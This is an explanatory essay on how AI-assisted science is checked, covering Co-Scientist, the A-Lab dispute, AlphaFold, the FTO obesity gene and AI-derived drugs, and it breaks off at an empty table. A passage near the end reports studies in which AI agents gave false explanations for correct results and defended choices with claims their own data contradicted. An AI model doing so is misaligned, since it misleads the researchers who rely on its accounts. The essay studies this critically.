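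The researchers added each drug at the same time as the scarring signal, so they showed only that a drug can prevent scars from forming, but many patients already have scars when they are diagnosed. The organoids also lacked immune cells, which are important in liver disease. Vorinostat had already reduced fibrosis in rodents, which supports the new result, but so had drugs against one of Peltz's targets that failed in the organoids, in two kinds of mouse model. For that target, either the mice or the organoids must be a poor guide to the human liver, and Guan and colleagues could not tell which from these experiments.

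### A mechanism the laboratory already knew

In the other well-known Co-Scientist case, the researchers already knew the answer to the question they gave the system. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, at Imperial College London, study stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. A cf-PICI makes its own protein shell but needs a tail from a phage to inject its DNA into a new cell. Phage tails usually fit only one species or a few strains, yet the team had found nearly identical cf-PICIs in several species.

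Penadés's team had already found, in experiments it had not published, that cf-PICIs take tails from many different phages. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* quotes Penadés saying that they deliberately set Co-Scientist a question they had explored themselves. Co-Scientist returned five ranked hypotheses within two days. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first matched the team's finding.

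Co-Scientist's background material contained useful clues, including a 2023 paper by the same group showing that cf-PICIs take tails from phages in the same cell. The missing step was that tailless shells could leave the cell and pick up tails outside it, including tails made in other species. *Ay! Ay! Ay! A.I*, a post on a microbial ecology blog, notes that seven other AI systems received the same information and none suggested this step.

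Laboratory work can turn such a hypothesis into a finding. In *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible chromosomal island mobilization*, He, Patkowski and colleagues (2025) mixed tailless shells collected from *Klebsiella* bacteria with tails from a phage that infects *E. coli*. The cf-PICI then entered *E. coli* about 23 million times per millilitre of the *Klebsiella* preparation. The researchers detected no transfer without the tails or with tails from a different phage. They repeated each test four times.

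The researchers then also checked the result with genetic tests, which found the cf-PICI in all 16 of the *E. coli* colonies they examined, and with electron microscopes, which showed the small shells attached to the borrowed tails. When they replaced the genes for the parts that join shell to tail, the shells attached to different tails. ART has not yet been tested this way.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the drugs, partly because the experiments studied bacteria for their own sake rather than as a stand-in for patients. He and colleagues also saw the transfer when they grew the bacteria together. They have not yet shown how often the transfer happens in the human gut, where they found packaged cf-PICI DNA but could not tell whether the shells had tails.

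### The A-Lab dispute

An experiment can also go wrong or be misread. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published GNoME, a model that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures. DeepMind listed about 381,000 of them as stable, meaning that, according to calculations, they would not break down into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

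On the same day, a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published results from the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials. The team took its targets from a public database of calculated materials and used DeepMind's data to help check their stability. Software proposed recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Other software compared the resulting patterns with those expected from the target compounds. The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

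Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In some cases the software's match to the X-ray pattern was too poor to support any conclusion, and some of the compounds were already known. The most common problem was that the predictions did not account for disorder. They gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random. The critics argued that about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known materials of this disordered kind.

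An ordered crystal and a disordered one can contain the same elements in the same proportions and still be different materials. Ordering usually adds peaks to the X-ray pattern, but these can be very faint. If the software has only the ordered structure to compare with, it may report a good match even though those peaks are missing.

Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an automated laboratory could do. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but maintained that the A-Lab had made most of its targets. *Nature* later corrected the paper, which now reports 36 compounds from 57 targets and no longer calls the materials "novel" in its title.

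The A-Lab's weak point was identifying the product. Nobody disputed that its robots could mix and heat powders without help, which was a real achievement. Automation let the lab run many experiments quickly, but also let one faulty method of analysis affect all of them.

### The experimenter's regress

To find out whether the A-Lab's software identifies materials correctly, scientists need to know what is in the samples, which is what the software was used to determine. The sociologist Harry Collins called this kind of circle the experimenter's regress in *Changing Order* (1985). A good experiment is one that gives the right result, but when the right result is unknown, scientists have no simple way to tell which experiments are good.

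Collins's main example was the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected them with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. This might have meant that no waves were strong enough to detect, or that their detectors were worse than Weber's. Collins argued that logic and data alone could not settle which explanation was right, and that physicists reached agreement partly by judging one another's skill and credibility.

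Calibration offers a way to check whether a detector works. Weber's critics gave their detectors small artificial pulses of known energy and checked that the detectors registered them. A detector that reliably picks up such pulses should also pick up a gravitational wave of similar strength. Collins objected that this assumes a real wave would affect the detector in the same way, which was part of the dispute.

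The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that the critics had not relied on calibration alone. Weber preferred a different way of analysing the signals, so some of them applied his method to their own data and still found nothing. They also found mistakes in his work. A programming error had created false matches between detectors. Weber had also reported simultaneous signals from his detector and another group's, but the two sets of records used different time zones, so the signals were hours apart.

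Franklin's argument is stronger, at least for Weber's case. No single check proved that the critics were right, but Weber would have needed a separate explanation for each one. Collins is still right that every check rests on some assumption, and that people have to judge when they have done enough checking. Using several checks would also work for the A-Lab. Its operators could test the software on samples of known composition, including disordered ones, to see how often it gets them wrong. They could also examine disputed products with neutrons, which often distinguish metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

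Later gravitational-wave physicists tested themselves as well as their instruments. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly added a false signal to the data. Their colleagues found it, spent months analysing it and prepared a paper before learning in March 2011 that it was a test. LIGO detected its first real wave in September 2015, at two sites about 3,000 kilometres apart.

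Independent evidence of a different kind came on 17 August 2017, when the gravitational-wave detectors registered two neutron stars colliding and other instruments picked up signals that a fault in those detectors could not have produced. A satellite recorded a burst of gamma rays 1.7 seconds later, and within 11 hours astronomers had found a new point of light in the same part of the sky.

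## Does a finding need a known mechanism?

An experiment can establish that one thing causes another without showing how. Doctors began using penicillin widely in the 1940s because it cured infections that had often been fatal, but biochemists did not work out how it kills bacteria until 1965. Scientists can reasonably accept a finding long before they can explain it. But until they can explain it, they have little idea where it will fail or how to change the outcome.

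### Two accounts of explanation

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a particular change from start to finish. When one nerve cell signals to another, the entities include the two cells, a chemical messenger and the receptors that detect it. The activities are what these entities do. The first cell releases the messenger, which drifts across a narrow gap and binds to the receptors, changing the second cell's voltage. Organisation matters too, because the messenger could not cross if the cells were far apart. If a biologist draws an arrow between two stages but can't name the activity it stands for, that part of the mechanism is still unexplained.

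In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward asks for less than a known mechanism. On his account, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second in any other way, would change the second. A falling barometer predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain. On this account, an explanation also shows what would have happened if things had been different, and it needs to hold only over some range of changes. The rule that a spring stretches twice as far under twice the weight helps explain the spring's length, even though the rule fails when the weight is too heavy.

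The two accounts differ on Newton's law of gravitation. The law let astronomers calculate how an orbit would change if a planet were heavier or further away, but Newton admitted he did not know what caused the attraction. Under Woodward's account, the law is still an explanation. Machamer and colleagues were writing about biology, and did not claim that every explanation describes a mechanism. In biology the difference matters less, because researchers usually test each step of a proposed mechanism by changing it.

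### What knowing the mechanism adds

Penicillin stops bacteria from finishing their cell walls. It has no effect on viruses or on *Mycoplasma*, a group of bacteria that includes a common cause of pneumonia, because neither has these walls. A trial in pneumonia patients might show that penicillin failed in some of them, but not why. Knowing how resistance works also helps doctors choose a treatment. Some bacteria make an enzyme that breaks penicillin apart, so doctors often prescribe a related drug with another that blocks the enzyme. If that combination fails, a laboratory can check whether the proteins that build the wall have changed shape so that the drug no longer fits them.

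Mechanisms also affect how plausible a result is before anyone tests it. In 2000 the physician Leonard Leibovici randomly divided 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996 into two groups, and arranged for someone to pray for one group, years after the infections had ended. That group had had shorter fevers (p = 0.04) and shorter hospital stays (p = 0.01). Few readers concluded that prayer can change the past. If the chance of such an effect was one in a million beforehand, a positive result at a significance threshold of 0.01 and 80% power raises it to only about one in 12,500. The initial chance is so low because no known process could carry an effect backwards in time.

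Federica Russo and Jon Williamson made this reasoning a general claim about medicine in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, establishing a cause requires both evidence that it makes a difference to the outcome, usually a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism connecting the two. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a confounder, while a real mechanism may make no overall difference because another process cancels it out. Researchers had plausible mechanisms by which beta-carotene might protect against lung cancer, but the pills did harm.

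Critics of the thesis point out that doctors accept many treatments on the strength of trials alone. The philosopher Phyllis Illari answered this objection in 2011 by distinguishing evidence that some mechanism exists from knowledge of what it is. A large, well-run trial can provide evidence that a mechanism exists, because it leaves few other explanations for the difference between the groups. A thesis that requires only this evidence is easier to defend, but it requires much less, and would have allowed doctors to accept penicillin in 1945. Under the stronger version, which requires knowing the mechanism, Semmelweis's colleagues would have had to wait for one before adopting handwashing.

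### The end of theory?

In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, argued in *The End of Theory* that very large datasets were making scientific models unnecessary and that "correlation is enough". One of his main examples was Google, which matched ads to web pages without a theory of why people clicked on the ads.

Google applied a similar approach to influenza that year. Its researchers compared 50 million search terms with past records of doctor visits, and used the 45 that tracked those records best to estimate current cases. The system, Google Flu Trends, largely missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic. In early 2013, its estimate of the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness was more than double the figure American health officials recorded. David Lazer and colleagues found that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Changes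 to Google's search engine had probably altered what people typed. Without a theory of why people search for flu, researchers could not easily foresee when searches would stop tracking cases.

Anderson's claim holds up better for advertising, where a company gets new results every day and a wrong guess loses little money. Medicine also gives some support for doing without theory, although doctors rely on trials, not correlation alone. Doctors have used lithium to treat mania since 1949, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't show until 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and swelling.

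Vane's discovery helped explain why aspirin can cause stomach ulcers, since prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining. Biochemists later found that the enzyme that aspirin blocks has two forms, and companies designed drugs against the form more involved in pain. One of these, rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), caused fewer serious stomach problems than an older painkiller. But Merck withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as with a placebo. The mechanism was correct but did not include enough of what prostaglandins do in blood vessels.

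### Predictions from a model that nobody understands

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Nobody can fully follow how it reaches a prediction, and the predicted shape doesn't show how the real protein folds. Biologists use it because of how it performed in a recurring contest called CASP. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so the teams cannot have seen the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold typically placed a protein's backbone to within about one ångström, less than the width of most atoms, while the next best method was off by 2.8 ångströms. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) gives CASP much of the credit for AlphaFold, because the contest defined the problem clearly and measured everyone's progress in the same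 way.

A record like this is a good guide to similar cases, but not to very different ones. In 2025 Matthew Masters and colleagues tested a later version, AlphaFold 3, on a protein with a pocket that holds the small molecule ATP. They replaced the ATP-binding amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which should have weakened the binding. AlphaFold 3 still put the ATP in the same place. A model that had learned the forces involved would probably have moved it. Similarly, Channing and Ghosh cite an experiment in which a model predicted the paths of planets accurately but got the forces on them wrong.

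In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists don't need to understand a model if they use its output as a lead and then justify the claim independently. The theorems about knots are one example. Another is a neural network from 2018 that forecast where the aftershocks of earthquakes would occur. Seismologists noticed that its forecasts closely followed a known measure of stress in rock, which they could test directly. A year later, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's accuracy with a model that had two adjustable numbers instead of more than 13,000. Neither check required anyone to understand the network's internal workings.

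Duede's argument does not cover predictions that nobody checks. DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted structures, and laboratories will never measure most of those proteins. Khosrowi and Finn, in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, discuss an imaginary system, AlphaPot, which reconstructs broken pottery and has done well on pots whose original shape is known. They argue that its reconstruction of a pot nobody has seen whole can be evidence of the pot's shape, rather than only a hypothesis, at least in the sense of showing that the training data contain evidence the archaeologist cannot read for herself. By the same reasoning, an unchecked AlphaFold structure is somewhat like a reading from a calibrated instrument, and deserves trust only if the protein is like those AlphaFold was tested on.

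Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), argues that weak evidence linking the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity, usually limits understanding. She contrasts a network that detects skin cancer in photographs with one that supposedly detects sexual orientation from faces. Dermatologists have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer. No comparable evidence links faces to orientation, so the second network may be responding to grooming or styles of photograph.

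But the skin-cancer network is also a problem for Sullivan's argument. Some of its developers later noticed that it was more likely to call a mole malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph, presumably because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. The link between appearance and cancer was well established, but the network was partly relying on the ruler, and its opacity made this harder to notice. Evidence for the link is therefore necessary, but somebody also has to check that the model is using that link.

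### The *FTO* gene and obesity

In 2007 geneticists found that people with certain variants in a gene called *FTO* tend to be heavier. *IRX3 controls a SUMOylation-dependent differentiation switch in adipocyte precursor cells* (Bjune, Laber and colleagues, 2025) reports that people with two copies of the risk version have about 1.7 times the odds of obesity and on average 3 kg more fat than people with none. This is the strongest known link between a common variant and obesity, and it has replicated across ages and ethnic groups.

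*FTO* itself seemed the obvious cause. *FTO Obesity Risk Variants Are Linked to Adipocyte IRX3 Expression* recounts that changing the gene's activity in the hypothalamus, a part of the brain that controls appetite, changed how much mice ate. Mice with less *Fto* activity throughout the body had less fat. But these experiments did not show what the variants do. All 89 are in introns, which cells cut out before making the protein, so none of them alters the FTO protein.

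The variants could instead act on a different gene. DNA folds, so one stretch can touch and control a distant gene. In 2014 Scott Smemo, Marcelo Nóbrega and colleagues found that the region containing the variants touches *IRX3*, about half a million DNA letters away. In samples of human brain, the variants were associated with the activity of *IRX3* but not of *FTO*. Mice without *Irx3* weighed 25–30% less than normal mice.

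In *FTO Obesity Variant Circuitry and Adipocyte Browning in Humans* (2015), Claussnitzer, Dankel and colleagues tried to identify which variant was responsible and in which cells it acted. People usually inherit the 89 variants together, so comparing people cannot easily separate the variants' effects. The team began with maps of active DNA in 127 cell types. In the cells that develop into fat cells, the region contained an unusually long enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases gene activity.

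Based on how the DNA folds, the enhancer might control any of eight genes. In fat-cell precursors, two of them, *IRX3* and *IRX5*, were about twice as active in people with the risk version. This difference did not appear in whole fat tissue, where precursors are a small minority of the cells.

The team then compared DNA across species and singled out one variant, a single letter that is T in the safer version and C in the risk version. ARID5B, a protein that can switch genes off, attached to the DNA with the T but not to the DNA with the C. The team proposed that without ARID5B attached, *IRX3* and *IRX5* are too active early in a fat cell's development. More cells then become white fat cells, which store energy, and fewer become beige ones, which burn it as heat. The team tested these steps by changing them one at a time in human cells.

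| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Reduced ARID5B in cells with the safer version | *IRX3* and *IRX5* became as active as in risk cells |
| Reduced ARID5B in cells with the risk version | No effect |
| Reduced *IRX3* or *IRX5* in risk cells | Heat production rose sevenfold |
| Increased *IRX3* or *IRX5* in safer cells | Heat production fell to about an eighth |
| Edited T to C in safer cells, then back to T | Activity of both genes doubled, then returned to its low level |
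| Edited C to T in risk cells | Heat production rose sevenfold |

The editing experiments are the most convincing because they changed one letter and left the other variants unchanged. They tie the variant to *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which experiments on the *FTO* gene itself could not do. Claussnitzer and colleagues also bred mice whose fat tissue made an altered form of *Irx3* intended to block the normal protein. These mice were much leaner than others, although they ate about as much and were about as active.

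Later work has supported parts of this account and contradicted others. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *IRX3 Overexpression Enhances Ucp1 Expression In Vivo*, point out that the altered form of *Irx3* can increase the protein's activity in some contexts instead of blocking it. When they gave mice extra human *IRX3* in heat-producing fat, the mice burned more energy and became leaner, the opposite of what the 2015 account would suggest. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *IRX3 Promotes the Browning of White Adipocytes*, had found that reducing *IRX3* made mouse and human fat cells less able to turn into the heat-producing kind. A drug that blocked *IRX3* in fat, which would make people thinner under the 2015 account, would make them fatter if these two papers are right.

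Timing may explain some of the conflict. The 2015 experiments concerned the first days of a fat cell's development, while Zhang's mice made the extra protein in cells that had already begun to produce heat. The amount of protein may matter too. Bjune and colleagues removed *IRX3* completely from mouse embryonic cells and found that the cells became less likely to turn into fat cells at all and more likely to turn into bone.

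The single letter is probably not the whole cause either. *Extensive pleiotropism and allelic heterogeneity mediate metabolic effects of IRX3 and IRX5* (2021) reports that several of the variants affect several enhancers, in the brain as well as in fat. Researchers had long disagreed about which tissue mattered, but Nóbrega, who worked on the study, told UChicago Medicine that "everyone was right" (*Expression of obesity-associated genes correlate with metabolic and behavioral changes*).

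Laber, Forcisi and colleagues (2021), in *Linking the FTO obesity rs1421085 variant circuitry*, deleted 82 letters of DNA around the matching site in mice. The deletion slightly reduced body weight, but only in males on a high-fat diet. *Irx3* activity fell by 35% in fat-cell precursors from under the skin but rose by half in those from around the sex organs. *Fto* activity did not change in any tissue they examined.

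*FTO in health and disease*, a review from December 2024, still lists *FTO* itself as one possible target of the variants. The evidence favours *IRX3* and *IRX5*, since changing the DNA at this site altered their activity but not that of *Fto*. It's much less clear whether more *IRX3* in fat is good or bad, or how much of the extra weight comes from fat cells and how much from appetite. These uncertainties don't affect the original pattern, so a doctor could use it to estimate risk without knowing which gene is responsible.

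### Explanations on demand

The mistaken explanation of the *FTO* pattern came from real experiments, and researchers took years to show what was wrong with it. A language model can produce a plausible mechanism for almost any result, true or false, in seconds.

People are also good at explaining whatever result they are given. In a 1980 experiment, Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross gave some participants evidence that risk-takers make better firefighters, and others evidence that they make worse ones. Participants could explain either result. The experimenters then revealed that they had invented the evidence, but many participants still believed in the link, especially those who had written an explanation for it.

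The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned in 2024 that AI could produce "illusions of understanding" in science. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do because a model has given them a fluent account of it. They may believe they are considering every reasonable hypothesis when they are considering only those that suit AI tools. They may also forget that a model reflects its developers' choices and the biases in its training data. Messeri and Crockett based their argument on philosophy and earlier psychology, and did not measure what happens when scientists use AI.

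Eulig (2026), in *Position*, looked for false explanations in the work of AI agents. The agents were given a simulation of a light sensor buried in ice and had to find out whether the light's arrival times could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. A muon travels in a straight line and gives off light at a fixed angle, so light from part of its track reaches the sensor in a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a shower of particles whose light arrives more gradually. A good measure is therefore the share of light that arrives within a nanosecond of the first photon. At 10 metres, this share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

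Three of the five agents that received only the open question calculated a slightly different quantity, the share of light arriving in roughly the first quarter of each event. At 10 metres, this was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, so it separated them well. The agents explained the difference by saying that electrons produce the sharper early burst, but in fact muons do. The share is higher for electrons because they produce more light and a few late photons lengthen the event, so most of the light falls in its first quarter.

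Eulig found a false or overextended explanation attached to a correct result in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. The samples are small and come from one simulated problem, and newer models may do better. Eulig also planted a false claim in the instructions for five of the runs, and all five agents rejected it after looking at the data. One then defended its choice of measure with claims that its own data contradicted.

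Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a larger study of 619 scientific reasoning tasks, many of them in chemistry. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They successfully used contradictory evidence to revise their answer only 26% of the time. The study did not test models trained to reason step by step, which might have done better. But reading such a model's steps is not a reliable check. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes an experiment in which replacing a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task.

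Language models have some ability to tell true results from false ones. In 2024 Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues showed models and neuroscientists pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with its result altered. The models picked the genuine one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. But choosing between two results is different from explaining one that the user has presented as true. A researcher could ask a model to explain the opposite result as well. If both explanations sound equally good, neither is much reason to believe the result it explains.

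A better test is to use the explanation to predict something new. Eulig proposes checking each claim under conditions different from those that produced it, which catches explanations the agent has extended too far. Recalculating the result with the correct measure catches the rest, but a researcher making a new discovery would not know that measure. If electrons produced the sharper burst, the three agents' measure should still have differed between the particles at 25 metres. In the agents' own data, it was 51% for both.

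## When is a true finding useful, and who decides?

Geneticists have known since 2007 that people with certain variants in *FTO* tend to be heavier, but that knowledge has not yet produced a treatment for obesity. A finding can be real and partly explained without being much use to anyone. Its usefulness depends on how large the effect is and whether people can act on it at a reasonable cost.

### Significance and importance

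Suppose software searches the health records of a million people and finds a correlation of 0.005 between a blood protein and blood pressure. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about one divided by the square root of the number of people, or 0.001 here. The correlation is therefore five standard errors from zero, which meets particle physicists' standard for a discovery.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it explains, which here is 0.0025%. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 16 mmHg, people whose protein level is one standard deviation above average will have blood pressure only 0.08 mmHg higher. That difference is too small for a doctor to notice or a cuff to measure. The correlation may not reflect biology, since a slight confounder could produce it.

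Explained variance can also make an important effect look trivial. The trial of beta-carotene in American doctors also tested aspirin. Over about five years, 139 of the 11,037 doctors on aspirin had a heart attack, compared with 239 of the 11,034 on a placebo. Aspirin explained only about 0.1% of the variance in heart attacks, because few doctors in either group had one. But it prevented about nine heart attacks per 1,000 men, which is a better measure of importance because doctors can weigh it against aspirin's harms.

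### True findings that change nothing

Some true findings are useless because somebody already knew them. In 1994 the journal *Diabetes Care* published Mary Tai's method for calculating the area under a curve of blood-sugar readings. The method worked, but readers pointed out that it was the trapezoidal rule, which mathematicians had used for centuries. Software that searches data without searching the literature can easily repeat this mistake.

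Other findings are new but don't help anyone make a better decision. The blood protein CA125 often rises in women with ovarian cancer, so British researchers ran a trial of more than 200,000 women to test whether screening for it would save lives. Yearly blood tests, with scans for women with worrying results, found more cancers at an early stage, but about 0.6% of women died of the disease whether or not they had been screened.

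A finding that holds in only one population may be very useful there, even if it is useless elsewhere. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, occasionally causes a skin reaction that can be fatal. In people of Han Chinese descent, the risk is concentrated in carriers of a particular immune-gene variant. Doctors in Taiwan tested 4,877 patients before treatment and gave other medicines to the roughly 8% who carried the variant. At past rates, about ten patients would have had the reaction, but none did. The variant is so rare in Europeans that testing all of them would prevent very few cases.

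Acting on a true finding can also do more harm than good. In 2018 a trial of aspirin in 19,114 healthy older people, most at least 70, recorded 448 cardiovascular events with aspirin and 474 with a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Major bleeding occurred in 361 people taking aspirin and 265 taking the placebo. The result in doctors was true, but older people bleed more easily, and by 2018 many had other ways to reduce their risk of a heart attack.

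### Findings with no present use

In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), the educator Abraham Flexner argued that scientists should be free to follow their curiosity because nobody can foresee which discoveries will be useful. Radio, for example, depended on work on electromagnetic waves by James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz, neither of whom was trying to invent anything. In 1992 John Eng reported finding a hormone-like molecule in the venom of the Gila monster, a desert lizard, and a synthetic version became a diabetes drug in 2005.

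Two studies have tried to measure systematically how often useless findings become useful, which famous successes can't show. In 2017 Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones found that about 80% of research papers with at least one citation connect to a later patent through a chain of citations. But a chain can be long, and a citation doesn't mean the invention depended on the paper. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues examined 101 papers, published in leading journals between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers explicitly promised a new treatment or means of prevention. By 2002, five of the findings had led to a licensed use, and only one of those was widely used.

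Flexner's argument is a good reason to publish odd findings and keep them where others can look them up, which costs little, but a weaker reason to pay for trials of all of them.

### How many biomarkers and drugs survive

A biomarker is something measurable in the body that indicates disease or predicts its course. In 2011 the biologist George Poste estimated that more than 150,000 papers had reported thousands of biomarkers, and that fewer than 100 of those biomarkers were in routine clinical use. Many papers concern the same marker, so these numbers don't give an exact success rate, but the rate is clearly low.

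A marker can separate patients from healthy people well in a study and still fail as a screening test. Suppose a test detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, and the disease affects one person in 1,000. Among 100,000 people, the test will find 95 of the 100 cases but also flag 4,995 healthy people. Only about 2% of those with a positive result will have the disease. The rest may have further scans or even surgery they don't need.

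More people have counted drug failures, because companies have to test drugs in stages. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, usually in a small number of healthy volunteers. Phase 2 tests for signs of benefit in patients, and phase 3 tests whether the benefit is real in a larger group. BIO, an American biotechnology trade group, calculated how often drugs advanced to the next stage between 2011 and 2020.

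| Stage | Share that advance | Left of 1,000 drugs entering phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 52% | 520 |
| Phase 2 | 29% | 150 |
| Phase 3 | 58% | 87 |
| Regulator's review | 91% | 79 |

Genetic evidence improves a drug programme's odds of reaching the market. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, checked drug programmes against known links between genes and diseases. They counted a programme as genetically supported if the gene for the drug's target was linked to the intended disease or a very similar one. Supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to the market. If 10% of all programmes succeed and about 7% have genetic support, the success rates are roughly 23% with support and 9% without.

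The advantage was larger when researchers were more confident about which gene was responsible, so working out whether the *FTO* variants act on *FTO* or *IRX3* has practical value. For diseases caused by a single gene, the ratio rose to 3.7. The size of a variant's effect made no detectable difference, which is plausible because a drug can greatly change a protein that a common variant may change only slightly.

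This comparison is itself observational, since nobody assigned genetic support to programmes at random. Much of the support also came too late to guide development. Of 38 launched drug uses with support from genome-wide studies and a known launch year, 18 gained that support only in or after the launch year.

The ratio also doesn't mean that a typical gene linked to a disease will make a good drug target. Minikel and colleagues found that only two of the 645 genes newly linked to type 2 diabetes since 2020 were targets of launched drugs, compared with four of the 19 genes in which rare mutations cause diabetes-related conditions. Some of the unused genes may still prove useful, because drug programmes that began with genetic evidence have taken an average of 13 years to reach a first trial and 21 to reach approval.

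### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the drug's target, an enzyme called TNIK, and then to design the molecule. For the phase 2a trial, which was mainly meant to test safety, Insilico Medicine (2026) recruited 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Each patient took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks.

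The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the 18 patients on the highest dose, 60 mg in a single daily pill, gained an average of 98.4 mL (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20.3 mL (interval −116.1 to 75.6). *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* notes that the gain exceeds 80 mL, roughly the smallest difference that matters to patients.

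The difference between the two groups, about 119 mL, matters more. Based on the published intervals, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −10 to 250 mL. The result is encouraging, but chance could explain it. Results for quality of life were largely inconclusive. Seven of the 18 patients on that dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo.

The phase 2a trial of rentosertib showed that AI can design a molecule fit to test in patients. McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, writes that phase 2a settled both this and whether AI can identify a target. But a target is good only if acting on it helps patients, which the phase 3 trial should show. That trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. Its main measure is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity,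 and it will also record how soon the disease progresses.

Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose, so full results cannot arrive before late 2027. Even a good result would not show how well the drug works outside China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists a separate American phase 2a trial, planned for 60 patients, which could give an early indication of that.

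### REC-994

REC-994 reached a similar point before it failed. Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, developed it for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain can bleed or cause seizures. The company found the drug with an early form of its technology, which used software to analyse images of cells.

Its phase 2 trial gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The main measure was again safety, and the drug met the trial's safety goal. Recursion (2025) reported "promising trends" at the higher dose. The total volume of the abnormal vessels shrank in 50% of the 20 patients measured on that dose, compared with 28% of 18 on placebo. But the difference between the two groups in average change in volume was far from statistically significant (p = 0.449). The trial was too small to establish a benefit, as Recursion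 acknowledged.

The company also looked at many other outcomes. A general disability score moved in the right direction, but new bleeds were about equally common in each group. BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* says that neither patients nor doctors reported improvement. With so many measures, a few are likely to look promising even if a drug does nothing.

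Most patients who finished the year stayed in the study, and those who had been on placebo switched to the higher dose. If the drug worked, their scans should have begun to improve, but they didn't. The earlier trends in the other patients also faded. In a statement published in Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025), Recursion said the results resembled what it would expect without treatment. It ended the trial in May 2025.

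The patient group, Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, has since taken over the drug. According to its *REC-994 Assets Transferred*, the group signed a licence on 1 May 2026 and plans to study the trial's data and blood samples to find out who responded and why. That is a reasonable use of existing samples, but any pattern it finds among 62 people would need to be tested in a new trial.

### AI-derived drugs as a group

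The failure of REC-994 is weak evidence about AI in general, since most drugs fail in trials and this one came from an early system. Success rates for groups of AI-derived drugs are more informative, but the groups are still small. ProMarket cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen molecules. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives figures from PitchBook, a financial data company. Roland (2026) summarises the most recent figures in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*. They come from IQVIA, a health data company, and cover programmes at small drug companies over three years.

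| Analysis | AI-derived drugs, phase 1 | AI-derived drugs, phase 2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
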